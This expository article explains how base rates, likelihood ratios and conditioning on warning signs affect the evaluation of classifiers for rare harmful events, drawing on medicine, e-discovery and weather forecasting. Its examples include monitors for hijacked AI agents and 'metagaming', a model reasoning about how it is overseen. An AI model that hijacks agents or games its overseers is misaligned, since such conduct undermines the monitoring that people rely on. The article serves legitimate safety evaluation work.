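# Conditioned Reference Distributions for Evaluating Classifiers of Rare Harmful Events

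## Base rates, error rates and reference distributions

A classifier of harmful events takes a case, such as a conversation or a log of computer commands, and labels it harmful or harmless. How likely either label is to be correct depends on how common harm is in the population the case came from, which is called the reference distribution. An evaluator conditions this distribution by narrowing it to cases that share a known feature, such as a warning sign specified in advance. "Conditioned reference distribution" is not an established term, but medicine, law and weather forecasting have older names for parts of the idea.

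### Two screening tasks

Companies that run chat assistants search ordinary conversations for the few in which a user asks for something harmful or is in danger. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports initial estimates that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and about 0.01% contain possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. These users are in distress and most mean no harm to others, but the same arithmetic applies to detecting them as to detecting malicious requests. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

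The other task concerns the AI system's own conduct. An AI agent is a language model that does work by calling tools such as mail clients, payment services and file systems. Nearly all of that work is harmless. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of whole trajectories (the full record of each run) before restoring access.

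An outsider can also hijack an agent by planting instructions in a web page or e-mail that the agent reads. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested classifiers that read the record of each finished session and send suspicious ones to an analyst. Their recall figures therefore measure the share of hijacks found after the session ended, and do not measure how much harm was prevented.

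### The two-by-two table

Suppose that a company screens 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful. The figures are invented, and chosen to come out whole.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The base rate, the share of harmful cases before anyone sees a verdict, is 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. Four other quantities come from the table:

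- Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags: 90 of 100, or 90%. Medicine calls it sensitivity.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the classifier flags: 999 of 99,900, or 1%. Medical papers usually report one minus this rate, under the name specificity.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful: 90 of 1,089, or 8.3%. Its medical name is positive predictive value.
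- Residual risk is the share of unflagged cases that are harmful: 10 of 98,911, or about 0.01%. It equals one minus the negative predictive value, and lawyers who review documents for litigation call it elusion.

Recall and the false-positive rate each divide a cell of the confusion matrix by its column total, the number of cases that are actually harmful or actually harmless, so computing them requires already knowing which cases are harmful. Precision and residual risk divide by row totals, the number of cases that received each verdict. Most laboratory tests of classifiers measure recall and the false-positive rate, but a reviewer who has a verdict and wants to know whether the case is harmful needs precision or residual risk.

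It is easy to confuse the denominators, because the ten missed cases are 10% of the harmful conversations, 0.0101% of the unflagged ones and 0.01% of all conversations. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations with a mental health assistant, reports two such figures separately. Among sessions in which clinicians confirmed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury, its main measure is the share in which neither the classifier's banner nor the model gave the user crisis resources. The study also bounds such failures as a share of all conversations, using clinicians' blinded review of 600 randomly drawn sessions. This second share can be small even when the main measure is high.

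Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor summary of the table. The classifier above gets 98,991 cases right, or 99.0%, but an always-negative classifier, which calls every case harmless, gets 99.9%. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013) leave accuracy out of their discussion in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* because, they note, an always-negative test is 99.9% accurate at this base rate.

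Data from real deployments often fill only part of the confusion matrix. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* describes how Welsh police ran facial-recognition software on about 170,000 football fans in Cardiff in 2017. The software flagged 2,470 people as possible matches for persons of interest, and 2,297 of those flags were wrong, so precision was 7%. These counts cover only the people flagged, so recall and residual risk remain unknown without a count of the persons of interest the software missed.

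The column headings also refer to the true status of each case, but in practice a clinician, an analyst or another model supplies that label and may be wrong. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used a language model to grade ChatGPT's replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and they caution that their rates come from a validated but possibly imperfect procedure. When the true rate is a few cases in 100,000, a grader that wrongly flags a few harmless cases in 100,000 can double the apparent base rate.

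### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule connects the columns to the rows. It is simplest in odds, the number of harmful cases set against the number of harmless ones. Before any verdict the odds in the table are 100 to 99,900, or 1 to 999. The rule is then:

odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a verdict is the probability of that verdict on a harmful case divided by its probability on a harmless one. Each of the two verdicts has its own:

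positive likelihood ratio = recall ÷ false-positive rate = 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90

negative likelihood ratio = (1 − recall) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate) = 0.10 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.101

A flag therefore multiplies odds of 1 to 999 by 90, giving 90 to 999, as in the top row of the table. The corresponding probability is the first number divided by the sum of both, 90 ÷ 1,089, which is again 8.3%. A negative verdict multiplies the same starting odds by 0.101, giving about 1 to 9,890, which is equivalent to the 10 to 98,901 in the second row.

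The rule follows from the cell counts. The number of harmful cases times recall gives the flagged harmful cases, and the number of harmless cases times the false-positive rate gives the flagged harmless cases. The odds that a flagged case is harmful are the first product divided by the second. The total number of flags cancels, so it isn't needed. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, state the rule in medical terms, where post-test odds equal pre-test odds times the likelihood ratio.

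A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the further the ratio is from 1 in either direction, the stronger the evidence from the verdict. But even strong evidence can leave the probability of harm low. Here a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 90, yet more than nine in ten flagged conversations are harmless because harm is so rare overall.

### Rare among which cases?

The starting odds must come from a population that the classifier does not supply. Scientific American gives the example of a blood test for a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The test detects every case and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people picked at random, about 11 test positive and one of them is ill, so a positive result means a 9% chance of disease. The article puts a patient who arrives with a distinctive rash and a high fever in "a different statistical bucket", because the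 comparison is now with other people who have those symptoms, among whom the disease is far more common.

Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the reference class problem. Hajek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, says it arises when we want to assign a probability to something that we can classify in various ways. A reference class is a population defined by stated criteria. Devanesan, in *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case*, gives the example of men with diabetes. To learn their probability of a heart attack over ten years, we observe a group of them for ten years and count how many have one. But each of these men also belongs to the class of all men and to the class of diabetic men his own age, and the proportion who have a heart attack may differ between these classes.

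A conversation with an AI system also belongs to several reference classes at once, and its base rate depends even on whether we count messages or users. OpenAI estimated that signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages and among 0.07% of users active in a given week. The rate for users is seven times higher because a user sends many messages and is counted if even one shows these signs. Someone who reads 0.07% as the chance that a given message needs attention starts with odds seven times too high.

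The source of the traffic can matter far more than the unit. Williams and colleagues looked for "metagaming", a model's reasoning about how people oversee it, in GPT-5.2's output. Their monitor found it in 0.12% of ordinary production conversations and in 62% to 76% of samples from tests written to probe the model's alignment. Metagaming is a sign that interests safety researchers, not a harm in itself. An analyst who applied the test set's starting odds to production traffic would set them more than a thousand times too high.

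A third way to define the population is by a warning sign. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that conversations in which the user's mood towards the assistant worsens are roughly twice as likely to contain problems. The conditional base rate is the share of harmful cases within such a subgroup. Doctors use a similar measure, the pretest probability. Kohn and colleagues define it as the prevalence among patients like the one being evaluated, and prefer it to plain prevalence. Weather forecasters make similar use of climatology, the long-run frequency of an event at a given place and season.

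A published rate applies to the population it was measured on, even when nobody chose that population for a theoretical reason. Williams and colleagues exclude temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from the company's programming tools from their production figures, and they ask readers to treat their forecasts as conditional on the traffic sampled. The choice of population matters more for some behaviours than for others. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had recent OpenAI models answer prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and compared the failure rates with those in production. About 95% of the WildChat estimates fell within a factor of eleven of the production rate. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most closely tied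 to agent work, which makes up little of WildChat, than for the rest.

No rule identifies a single correct population. A narrower population resembles the case at hand more closely but contains fewer checked cases, so its base rate is less certain. An evaluator can choose the population that fits the decision and state which one it is. For example, a company deciding how many reviewers to hire needs the base rate over all its traffic, while a reviewer judging one alarming conversation needs the rate among similar conversations.

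### What depends on the base rate and what on the mix of cases

Precision and residual risk depend directly on the base rate. With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate, Bayes' rule gives:

precision = *br* ÷ [*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

residual risk = *b*(1 − *r*) ÷ [*b*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]

If the 100,000 conversations contained 1,000 harmful ones instead of 100, the same classifier would flag 900 of them along with 990 harmless ones. Precision would rise from 8.3% to 47.6%, and residual risk would rise from 0.01% to 0.1%.

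Test designers can change a test's precision without meaning to when they choose how many people with and without a condition to include. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of spinal epidural abscess, a rare infection near the spinal cord, that matched 63 patients who had the disease with 126 who did not. Three classic symptoms appeared together in five patients with the disease and one without, so the investigators reported a precision of five in six, or 83%. That figure holds only where a third of similar patients have an abscess, because the investigators had fixed the ratio at one to two. The likelihood ratio does not depend on that choice, and is 5/63 divided by 1/126, or 10. At a base rate of 1%, the three symptoms together raise the odds of an abscess from 1:99 to 10:99, which gives a precision of about 9%.

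Evaluations of agent monitors have the same weakness. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven of them. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation varied the share. One of their detectors, a simple statistical model of which tools the agent called and how it behaved, had a recall of 77% and a false-positive rate of 19%. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision would be 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for each true one, and at a rate of 0.1% its precision would be 0.4%.

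These calculations vary the base rate while holding recall and the false-positive rate fixed. This is mathematically valid, but recall is an average over obvious and subtle attacks, and the false-positive rate is an average over easy and hard harmless cases. Each rate changes when its mix of cases changes, which is known in medicine as the spectrum effect. The same detector flagged 11.8% of plainly harmless sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives, the harmless sessions that resemble attacks. About 27% of the harmless test sessions were hard negatives, so the overall false-positive rate was 19%. With the attack rate still at 2%, precision would be 11.7% if every harmless session were plainly harmless and 3.9% if every one were a hard negative.

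Selection can distort both averages at once. Kohn and colleagues cite a study of 1,366 children in which pain in the lower right abdomen was present in 96% of those with appendicitis and 95% of those without. The likelihood ratio was 1.0, as if the pain had no diagnostic value. But every child in the study had had surgery to remove the appendix, and surgeons had seldom operated on a child without that pain. The ratio of 1.0 is correct for children who have had the surgery, but a doctor deciding whether to operate needs the ratio for children who arrive with suspected appendicitis.

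## Why a negative verdict on a rare event may add little to the base rate

A test with a likelihood ratio of 1 has no diagnostic value, but its negative results can be right almost every time if the condition is rare enough. Suppose a company screens 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. Its classifier has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
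|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 80 | 9,999 | 10,079 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 989,901 | 989,921 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 989,921 unflagged conversations, 20 are harmful, so the classifier's negative verdicts are right 99.998% of the time. An always-negative classifier is right 99.99% of the time, only 0.008 of a percentage point less. Even a classifier that never missed a harmful conversation could gain only 0.01 of a point, because only 0.01% of all conversations are harmful.

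### Being right and being evidence

A negative verdict can be probably correct without being evidence of harmlessness, because rarity alone can make it probably correct. To be evidence, the verdict must be less common for harmful conversations than for harmless ones, which means a negative likelihood ratio below 1. Here the ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.20, so a negative verdict cuts the odds of harm to about a fifth, from 1:9,999 to roughly 1:49,495. This is fairly good evidence, but it barely raises the percentage of correct negatives because that percentage starts so close to 100.

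Suppose the company replaces the classifier with a lottery that flags 1% of conversations at random. On average, the lottery flags one harmful conversation and 9,999 harmless ones, which leaves 99 harmful conversations among 990,000 unflagged. The residual risk is 99 ÷ 990,000, or 0.01%, which is the base rate. The residual risk would be the same if the lottery flagged 5% or 50%, because it removes harmful and harmless conversations in equal proportion. The 1% lottery's negative likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.99, or 1.

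| Method | Recall | Harmful cases missed | Negative verdicts that are right | Overall accuracy | Negative likelihood ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always negative | 0% | 100 | 99.990% | 99.990% | 1 |
| Random flags on 1% | 1% | 99 | 99.990% | 98.990% | 1 |
| Weaker classifier, 1% false positives | 40% | 60 | 99.994% | 98.994% | 0.61 |
| The company's classifier | 80% | 20 | 99.998% | 98.998% | 0.20 |

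Evidence of about the same strength looks far more impressive when the condition is common. *TRIAGE*, a guide to reporting on medical AI, gives the example of a test with a recall of 80% and a negative likelihood ratio of 0.229, whose negative results are right 94.6% of the time. These figures imply that a fifth of the patients have the disease. An always-negative test would therefore be right 80% of the time, and this test's negative results are right nearly 15 percentage points more often.

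A classifier's negative verdicts can also be right more often on real traffic than in the laboratory, even if the classifier has not improved. According to *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations on medical imaging AI, studies submitted for regulatory approval commonly use a set of cases in which about half have the disease. On a test set with that mix, 83% of the company's classifier's negative verdicts would be right. On its real traffic, 99.998% are right, with the same recall and false-positive rate.

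Doctors use the mnemonic SNOUT for the idea that a negative result on a sensitive test rules a disease out. *Questioning the "SPIN and SNOUT" rule in clinical testing* objects that a test with low sensitivity can also have an acceptable negative predictive value when the disease is rare. As a simple safeguard, *Flow Cytometric Analyses of Lymphocyte Markers in Immune Oncology* compares the negative predictive value with 100% minus the prevalence, which is the value for a test that always returns a negative result. It cites a blood marker for excluding sepsis whose negative results were right 100% of the time at a prevalence of 4%, against 96% for calling every patient free of sepsis. Only about four of the study's 100 patients had sepsis, so the marker's perfect score depends on very few cases.

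### Finley's tornado forecasts

Weather forecasters argued over the same comparison in 1884. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts how J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes. He predicted tornadoes in 100 of his 2,803 forecasts, and 28 of those were right. He predicted no tornado in the other 2,703, and 23 of those were wrong. Overall he was right 96.6% of the time. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time without requiring "any study of the meteorological record".

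Gilbert's comparison discredits accuracy as a measure, but although Finley was less accurate than someone who always forecast no tornado, his negative forecasts were still evidence. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, calculated how random forecasts would do with the same number of tornado warnings. About 49 of the 2,703 negative forecasts would have been wrong, or 1.8%, which is the base rate of tornadoes. Finley got 23 wrong, or 0.85%. His negative likelihood ratio was about 0.46, so a forecast of no tornado roughly halved the odds of one.

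Two other critics tried to separate skill from chance. M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician, gave a forecaster credit only for successes beyond those expected by chance. By his formula, skill accounted for 92.3% of Finley's success with tornado forecasts but only 14.7% of his success with no-tornado forecasts. One flaw in the formula is that it also gives a perfect score to a forecaster who is always wrong. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed what amounts to recall minus the false-positive rate. Finley scores 0.523 on this measure, and the company's classifier scores 0.79. An always-negative classifier scores zero, as does random flagging on average.

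### Why accuracy and residual risk do not reveal recall

With *b*, *r* and *f* as before (base rate, recall and false-positive rate), accuracy is:

accuracy = *br* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)

In this sum, recall is multiplied by the base rate, here 0.0001. Raising recall from zero to 100% therefore adds only 0.01 of a percentage point to accuracy. Lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.99% adds practically the same amount. At this base rate, accuracy depends almost entirely on how often the classifier flags harmless conversations.

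There is another reason recall cannot be inferred from residual risk alone. When harm is rare, residual risk is close to the base rate multiplied by the negative likelihood ratio, so different combinations of the two can produce the same value. For example, a residual risk of 0.002% could come from a classifier with 80% recall on traffic where 0.01% of conversations are harmful, or from an always-negative classifier on traffic where 0.002% are harmful.

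Adding harmless traffic also lowers residual risk. If the company added a million automated test messages, all harmless and unflagged, the 20 missed conversations would be among 1,989,921 unflagged items instead of 989,921. Residual risk would fall by about half, even though the classifier would catch no more harmful conversations. To calculate recall, an evaluator needs to know how many harmful cases the classifier caught and how many it missed.

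Counting the missed cases requires reading unflagged conversations, and a random sample of them will usually contain no misses. Only one unflagged conversation in about 49,500 is harmful, so a reviewer who reads 2,400 of them has a 95% chance of finding no harmful ones. With the always-negative classifier, that chance would still be 79%. Finding no misses is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely with the good classifier as with the always-negative one, and is very weak evidence for choosing between them.

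### The elusion test

Lawyers routinely run a version of this check, called an elusion test. In US litigation, each side must search its own files and hand over the documents relevant to the dispute. Collections can run to millions of documents, so lawyers use search terms or a trained classifier to pick out those likely to be relevant, and they call the rest the null set. They then check a random sample from the null set, and the share that is relevant estimates the residual risk.

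Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, apply the test to what they call a vacuous review. If 1% of a collection is relevant and the review labels every document irrelevant, its elusion rate is only 1%. People in the industry commonly cite a rate that low as a sign of success, even though this review found none of the relevant documents.

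The usual sample is about 2,400 documents, which comes from the standard formula for a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence, 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.02² = 2,401. Calculators differ slightly, and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) remarks on the field's "odd fixation on the number 2399". The 0.25 assumes that half the documents are relevant. A two-point margin is narrow for a proportion near 50%, but it is 200 times the base rate in the example of the million conversations.

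Grossman and Cormack show how little a sample of 2,400 people can establish about a rare event. On a given day, about 617 of Canada's 38 million people learn that they have cancer. If a survey asked 2,400 Canadians whether they had received such a diagnosis that day, probably none would say yes. The 95% confidence interval would run from zero to 0.15%, or up to 57,000 people. The survey would confirm only that a diagnosis on any one day is unlikely, which we already knew.

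e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* describes a real search of 699,082 documents that had this difficulty. The lawyer running the search decided in advance that his final sample of discarded documents must contain no highly relevant ones. It contained none, but neither had his random sample from before the search, so the collection would have passed the same test before he searched it. He found 2 merely relevant documents in 1,507 before the search and 1 in 1,065 afterwards. The information scientist Herb Roitblat calculated that this difference was not statistically significant, which he said was hardly surprising with such small numbers. The lawyer replied that courts ask for reasonable effort, not certainty. That is a fair defence of how he conducted the search, but the empty sample adds little to it.

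Software can also report perfect recall when a sample of its discards contains no relevant documents. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* describes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which software reported 100% recall on this basis. An expert then reviewed a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how the workflow had treated each document, and found recall of 64%. Redgrave explains that the software had passed some relevant documents to human reviewers, who wrongly rejected them. The elusion test missed those documents because it sampled only the software's discards. The article's writer advises plaintiffs, who gain from stricter checks, but some courts had required samples from both the reviewed documents and the discards before the Redgrave study appeared.

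### Deal Genius v. O2COOL

In July 2023 a federal court in Illinois considered an elusion rate that was very low but still left room for doubt. In *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a patent dispute over a cooling fan worn around the neck, the parties disagreed about whether Deal Genius had handed over all its relevant e-mails. Philip Favro, an expert the court had appointed as special master to resolve such disagreements, ruled on the question.

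Deal Genius redid part of its search and produced 54 documents. It then sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in its null set and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. O2COOL asked for one more search of the null set for a term that combined "neck" and "fan" with the names of two people. The search returned 28 documents that had not been in the sample, and Deal Genius judged them all relevant. When O2COOL proposed a broader term, which matched 18 further documents and their attachments, Deal Genius refused to review the results.

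Favro accepted that parties may agree on a benchmark, such as 2%, below which they stop searching. But he added that they may need to run more searches despite a low elusion rate if the null set is large and few documents in the collection are relevant. An elusion rate of 0.08% in the null set, which had by then grown to 662,502 documents, meant that about 530 relevant documents had not been found. He thought a random search for them would be out of proportion to the case, so he ordered Deal Genius to read only the few documents that matched a well-chosen term, which he considered proportionate.

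He also blamed the make-up of the null set. Deal Genius had exported two employees' entire mailboxes, although the court's order covered only about four years of e-mail. He thought so many irrelevant documents made the sample less likely to catch relevant ones, so the 0.08% could be misleading. Such padding lowers the elusion rate without lowering the number of missed documents.

One of Favro's reasons for his conclusion is weaker than the conclusion itself. He questioned the elusion test's reliability because its sample contained none of the 28 documents. But a random sample of 2,397 from a null set of that size has about an 89% chance of missing all 28, even if the reviewers make no mistakes. The estimate from the sample was already hundreds of missed documents, so the 28 are consistent with it. The test's weakness was its imprecision. With only two relevant documents in the sample, a 95%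 confidence interval for the number left in the null set runs from about 70 to about 2,000.

The elusion rate also cannot show how good the original search was. If the 54 documents were all that Deal Genius had found, then 530 missed documents would mean a recall of about 9%. But Deal Genius had also produced well over 2,000 documents after Favro found its earlier searches incomplete. If 2,000 of those were relevant, recall would be about 79%, with the same elusion rate of 0.08%.

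The search that found the 28 documents worked because O2COOL knew what the missing e-mails were likely to mention. Grossman and Cormack recommend such searches when few documents are relevant and a reviewer can anticipate what the hard-to-find ones look like. They compare the method to audit sampling in accounting. The documents it finds are not a random sample, so reviewers cannot scale up their number to estimate how many remain.

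### What the base rate can justify

It can still be reasonable to rely on the base rate. If a company knows only that a conversation came from its traffic and that the classifier did not flag it, the chance of harm is about 1 in 49,500. A company that can read only a few thousand conversations a week is right to leave that one alone. But the chance was only 1 in 10,000 before the classifier ran, which is low enough to justify the same decision without a classifier.

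A negative verdict from the classifier lowers the probability of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 49,500. This change can matter even though it is less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Suppose that reading a conversation costs $1 and catching a harmful one prevents $20,000 of damage. At the base rate, reading a conversation prevents $2 of damage on average, so the company should read every one. After a negative verdict, it prevents only about $0.40, so the company should stop. Random flags would have left the average at $2, so the change in the decision is due to the classifier.

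The company must also estimate the base rate independently of the classifier. If it counts only the flags that reviewers confirm, it will find 80 harmful conversations and report a rate of 0.008%. If the classifier's recall were 10%, it would find 10 and report 0.001%. The worse classifier would therefore make the traffic look safer and its own negative verdicts seem more trustworthy. Similarly, a deployment with no alarms could mean that there were no harmful conversations or that the monitor detects nothing.

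Even a sound base rate is an average over all traffic, so it describes a conversation about which nothing else is known. A reviewer who has noticed a warning sign in an unflagged conversation needs the rate among conversations with that sign.

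## How conditioning on suspicious cases changes the inference

Suppose the company keeps a list of dangerous topics and counts a conversation as suspicious if it touches any of them. These conversations form the suspicious set, S.

Of the million conversations, S holds 5,080, of which 80 are harmful. The other 20 harmful conversations touch none of the listed topics. The classifier's verdicts, with the same totals as before, divide like this:

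| | Harmful, in S | Harmless, in S | Harmful, outside S | Harmless, outside S |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 64 | 2,000 | 16 | 7,999 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 3,000 | 4 | 986,901 |
| Total | 80 | 5,000 | 20 | 994,900 |

The conditional base rate in S is 80 in 5,080, or 1.57%. Among the 3,016 conversations in S that the classifier did not flag, 16 are harmful, so the residual risk is 0.53%. Outside S, the residual risk is 4 in 986,905, or 0.0004%. S therefore contains 16 of the 20 misses but only 0.3% of the unflagged conversations. The residual risk over all traffic, 0.002%, averages the two rates and is far too low for the conversations a reviewer is most likely to worry about, since the risk in S is about 260 times higher.

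The real classifier also has a larger advantage over the always-negative classifier in S. The always-negative classifier is correct on 98.4% of these conversations, while the real classifier's negative verdicts are correct 99.5% of the time. The gain is about one percentage point, compared with 0.008 of a point over all traffic.

### Bayes' rule inside the set

The rules of probability still hold when we restrict attention to a subset of cases. *Conditional Probability*, a chapter of online course notes, states the version needed here as "Bayes' rule with extra conditioning". Write *H* for harmful and *N* for a negative verdict. Then:

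P(*H* | *N*, S) = P(*N* | *H*, S) × P(*H* | S) ÷ P(*N* | S)

The vertical bar means "given", and S now appears behind every bar. The same equation holds for harmless cases, with "harmless" in place of *H*. Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(*N* | S) and leaves the odds form:

odds in S after a negative verdict = odds in S before it × (1 − recall in S) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate in S)

Recall in S is 64 of 80, or 80%, the same as over all traffic. The false-positive rate in S is 2,000 of 5,000, or 40%, compared with 1% over all traffic. The negative likelihood ratio in S is therefore 0.20 ÷ 0.60, or one third. Multiplying the starting odds of 80 to 5,000 by one third gives 16 to 3,000, which matches the table.

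Moving to S raises the starting odds from 1:9,999 to 1:62.5 and the negative likelihood ratio from 0.20 to 0.33. A negative verdict is still evidence of harmlessness in S, but weaker evidence than it is over all traffic. A flag loses much more of its value, with its likelihood ratio falling from 80 over all traffic to 2 in S, because the classifier flags so many harmless conversations about dangerous topics. The 40% is an invented figure, but close to the 38.7% that Abbasi and colleagues measured on hard negatives.

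Likelihood ratios differ between subgroups in medicine too. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an exercise test for coronary artery disease whose positive likelihood ratio was 3.8 in patients with systolic blood pressure above 140 and 17.0 in patients with lower pressure. If a patient's chance of disease before the test is 50%, a positive result raises it to 79% in the first group and 94% in the second.

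### Counting the same warning sign twice

It is tempting to update only the starting odds. The reviewer knows the base rate in S, and the classifier's documentation gives its recall and false-positive rate over all traffic, so the reviewer multiplies the two:

80/5,000 × 0.20/0.99 = 0.0032, or a probability of 0.32%

The correct answer is 0.53%. The mistake is to count the dangerous topic twice, since it has already raised the starting odds and also contributes to the classifier's overall performance. The false-positive rate of 1% is an average over 5,000 harmless conversations about dangerous topics, which the classifier flags 40% of the time, and 994,900 others, which it flags 0.8% of the time. The average is low mainly because harmless conversations about cooking or homework are easy to recognise. Those easy conversations are no longer relevant once the reviewer knows that a conversation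 is about a dangerous topic.

The figure of 0.32% would be right for a classifier that flagged only 1% of the harmless conversations in S. That classifier would flag 50 of them instead of 2,000, leaving 16 harmful conversations among the 4,966 unflagged.

The error is far larger for flagged conversations. Multiplying 80/5,000 by the overall positive likelihood ratio of 80 gives odds of 1.28, or a 56% chance that a flagged conversation in S is harmful. In fact, only 64 of the 2,064 flagged conversations in S are harmful, or 3.1%. A company that suspended users based on the 56% figure would expect about 44% of its suspensions to be mistaken, when 97% would be.

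Weisenthal and Chowdhry (2025), in *The information mismatch, and how to fix it*, describe the same error in medicine. A doctor suspects that a patient with a swollen calf has a blood clot in a deep vein. The Wells score, a checklist of symptoms and history, gives a pretest probability for patients like this one. The doctor then orders an ultrasound scan and looks up its sensitivity and specificity, which published studies report as averages over many kinds of patient. Combining these averages with the pretest probability gives a probability that is partly about this patient and partly about the average patient, which Weisenthal and Chowdhry call an "information mismatch". The scan is probably better at finding severe clots, and the Wells score already accounts for severity through the tenderness and swelling of the leg. Doctors who informally weigh the score against the scan's average accuracy,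 without calculating a probability, risk the same error.

The shortcut is valid if the test result is independent of the patient's other characteristics once the true disease status is known. Weisenthal and Chowdhry's equations require this, although they describe the condition as independence without mentioning disease status. A useful test and a useful symptom both depend on the disease, so they tend to occur together in the population as a whole, but this correlation does not invalidate the shortcut. The shortcut fails if they are still related among people who all have the disease, or among people who all lack it. In the example, the verdict does not depend on the topic among harmful conversations, since recall is 80% both inside and outside S. Among harmless conversations, however, the false-positive rate is about 50 times higher inside S, and this alone makes the shortcut wrong.

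Real data on a repeated test show how large the dependence can be. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analyses data from 1,309 patients in Oxford who had symptoms of possible colorectal cancer and took the same stool test twice. Ten of them had cancer. The second test was positive in 111 of the 1,299 patients without cancer, or 8.5%. But of the 129 cancer-free patients whose first test was positive, 63 also tested positive the second time, or 49%. If we treat a positive first test as the warning sign, 9 of 138 suspicious patients had cancer. After a second positive, 8 of 71 did, or 11%. Multiplying the odds in the suspicious group by the second test's overall likelihood ratio would have given a 40% probability of cancer. Ten cancers are too few to estimate reliably how often the second test misses one, but the false-positive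 rates are based on many more patients.

In both examples the shortcut makes a positive result look too strong. For a negative result the error can go either way, so a reviewer cannot correct the shortcut by adding a standard margin of caution. If the classifier had flagged 72 of the 80 harmful conversations in S instead of 64, with everything else in S unchanged and the overall rates still 80% and 1%, the residual risk in S would be 8 in 3,008, or 0.27%, and the shortcut's 0.32% would now be too high. Usher-Smith and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation where people have a disease if some trait, such as blood glucose, exceeds a threshold and the test measures that trait imperfectly. In riskier populations, a positive result became weaker evidence and a negative result became stronger evidence.

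Analysts still often ignore dependence between tests. *Evidence synthesis to inform model-based cost-effectiveness evaluations of diagnostic tests* examined 22 British health technology assessments, which advise the health service on which tests are worth buying. Sixteen considered a combination of tests. Most of those either did not discuss dependence between the tests or assumed there was none, and only two checked how much the assumption mattered.

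### Getting the conditional rates

The sure remedy is to measure the classifier's error rates inside S. Weisenthal and Chowdhry recommend that studies record patients' characteristics and report sensitivity and specificity for each kind of patient. They also describe an alternative, favoured by the statistician Frank Harrell and others, of estimating the final probability directly, without sensitivity and specificity. In the example, 16 of the 3,016 unflagged conversations in S are harmful, which gives a probability of 0.53%. An evaluator can compare this with 1.57% to see what the verdict added. Both methods need cases from S whose true status someone has checked, and published accuracy figures seldom come with them.

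With such cases in hand, an evaluator can combine the topic and the verdict in either order. One route starts from the odds over all traffic, multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of the topic, and then multiplies by the likelihood ratio of the verdict among conversations on that topic:

1/9,999 × 160 × 1/3 ≈ 1/187.5

The likelihood ratio of 160 comes from dividing the 80% of harmful conversations that touch a listed topic by the 0.5% of harmless ones that do. Updating on the verdict first lowers the odds to about 1:49,495. The topic's likelihood ratio must then come from unflagged conversations alone, where it is 264, and the result is again 1:187.5. In either order, the second piece of evidence needs a likelihood ratio conditional on the first. *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis* bases its statistical model on the same chain rule,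 because multiplying separate error rates gives the wrong result for dependent tests.

If nobody has measured the rates in S, Fanshawe and colleagues recommend trying a range of values for the dependence between tests. The overall error rates limit that range, but for rare events the limits can be too wide to be useful. Suppose a reviewer knows only the size and composition of S and the classifier's totals over all traffic. The classifier missed 20 harmful conversations, and any number of them from none to all could be in S. It also flagged 9,999 harmless conversations, which could include all 5,000 harmless ones in S or none of them. The overall figures are therefore compatible with a residual risk in S of anything from zero to 100%.

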